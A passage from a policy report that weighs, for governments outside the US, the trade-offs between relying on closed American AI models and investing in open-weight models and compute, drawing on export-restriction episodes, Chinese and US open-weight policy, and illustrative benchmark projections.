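| 2 | 21% | 11% | 1.9 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 4 | 11% | 3% | 3.8 hours | 14 hours |
| 6 | 5% | 1% | 7 hours | 53 hours |
| 8 | 3% | 0.2% | 14 hours | 199 hours |

By year 8 the gap in errors has shrunk to 3 points, and most users of the test would call the models equivalent. The gap in task length has grown to about 185 hours. These numbers are again invented, and real open developers increase their spending too, so their models would not fall behind this fast. But over the same period, a tax office that sorts letters can see open models catching up while a defence ministry sees them falling further behind. Each should follow the measure closest to its work, and a planner who serves both should track long tasks as well as benchmark scores.

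**Access to closed models.** By this measure, shifting investment away from compute was not justified in 2026, because foreign customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, whereas open models trail by months. Still, the restrictions could return. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that the commerce secretary, in the letter lifting them, reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the first to regain Mythos were around 100 organisations from a group that defends American critical infrastructure. If a future restriction is lifted in the same order and lasts six months, an open model would protect a foreign hospital better.

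Lawfare points out that a provider's power to switch off access is mostly theoretical today but will grow as critical infrastructure depends more on AI. A government should therefore watch its own dependence as well as American policy. If its power grid comes to rely on a closed model, its reserve needs more money even if American policy has not changed.

Özcan and colleagues foresaw a possible tiered policy that would encourage open release up to a certain level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. China's draft export rules partly resemble this. The final rules matter less than how officials apply them, so the best signal is whether the next Chinese model with more than 2 trillion parameters is released as open weights after the rules take effect. If officials refuse to allow it, adaptation of the most capable models would suffer first, while small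 national language models might see little change. American policy also needs watching, because Just Security describes a debate over whether American developers may publish the weights of their most advanced models at all. If both countries imposed limits, there would be far fewer sources of advanced open-weight models, and a joint model trained by allied countries would be easier to justify.

Some investments take longer to redirect than others. A ministry can end a fine-tuning project or reassign its engineers within months, but a grid connection or a new data centre can take years. Brookings warns that long development timelines make delay especially dangerous for middle powers. Winter-Levy and colleagues make the same point about Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could be certain that the investment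 would succeed.

This is a reason to secure a site and its power supply early, wait to buy chips until the signals are clearer, and keep a small permanent team to maintain the tools, data and tests.
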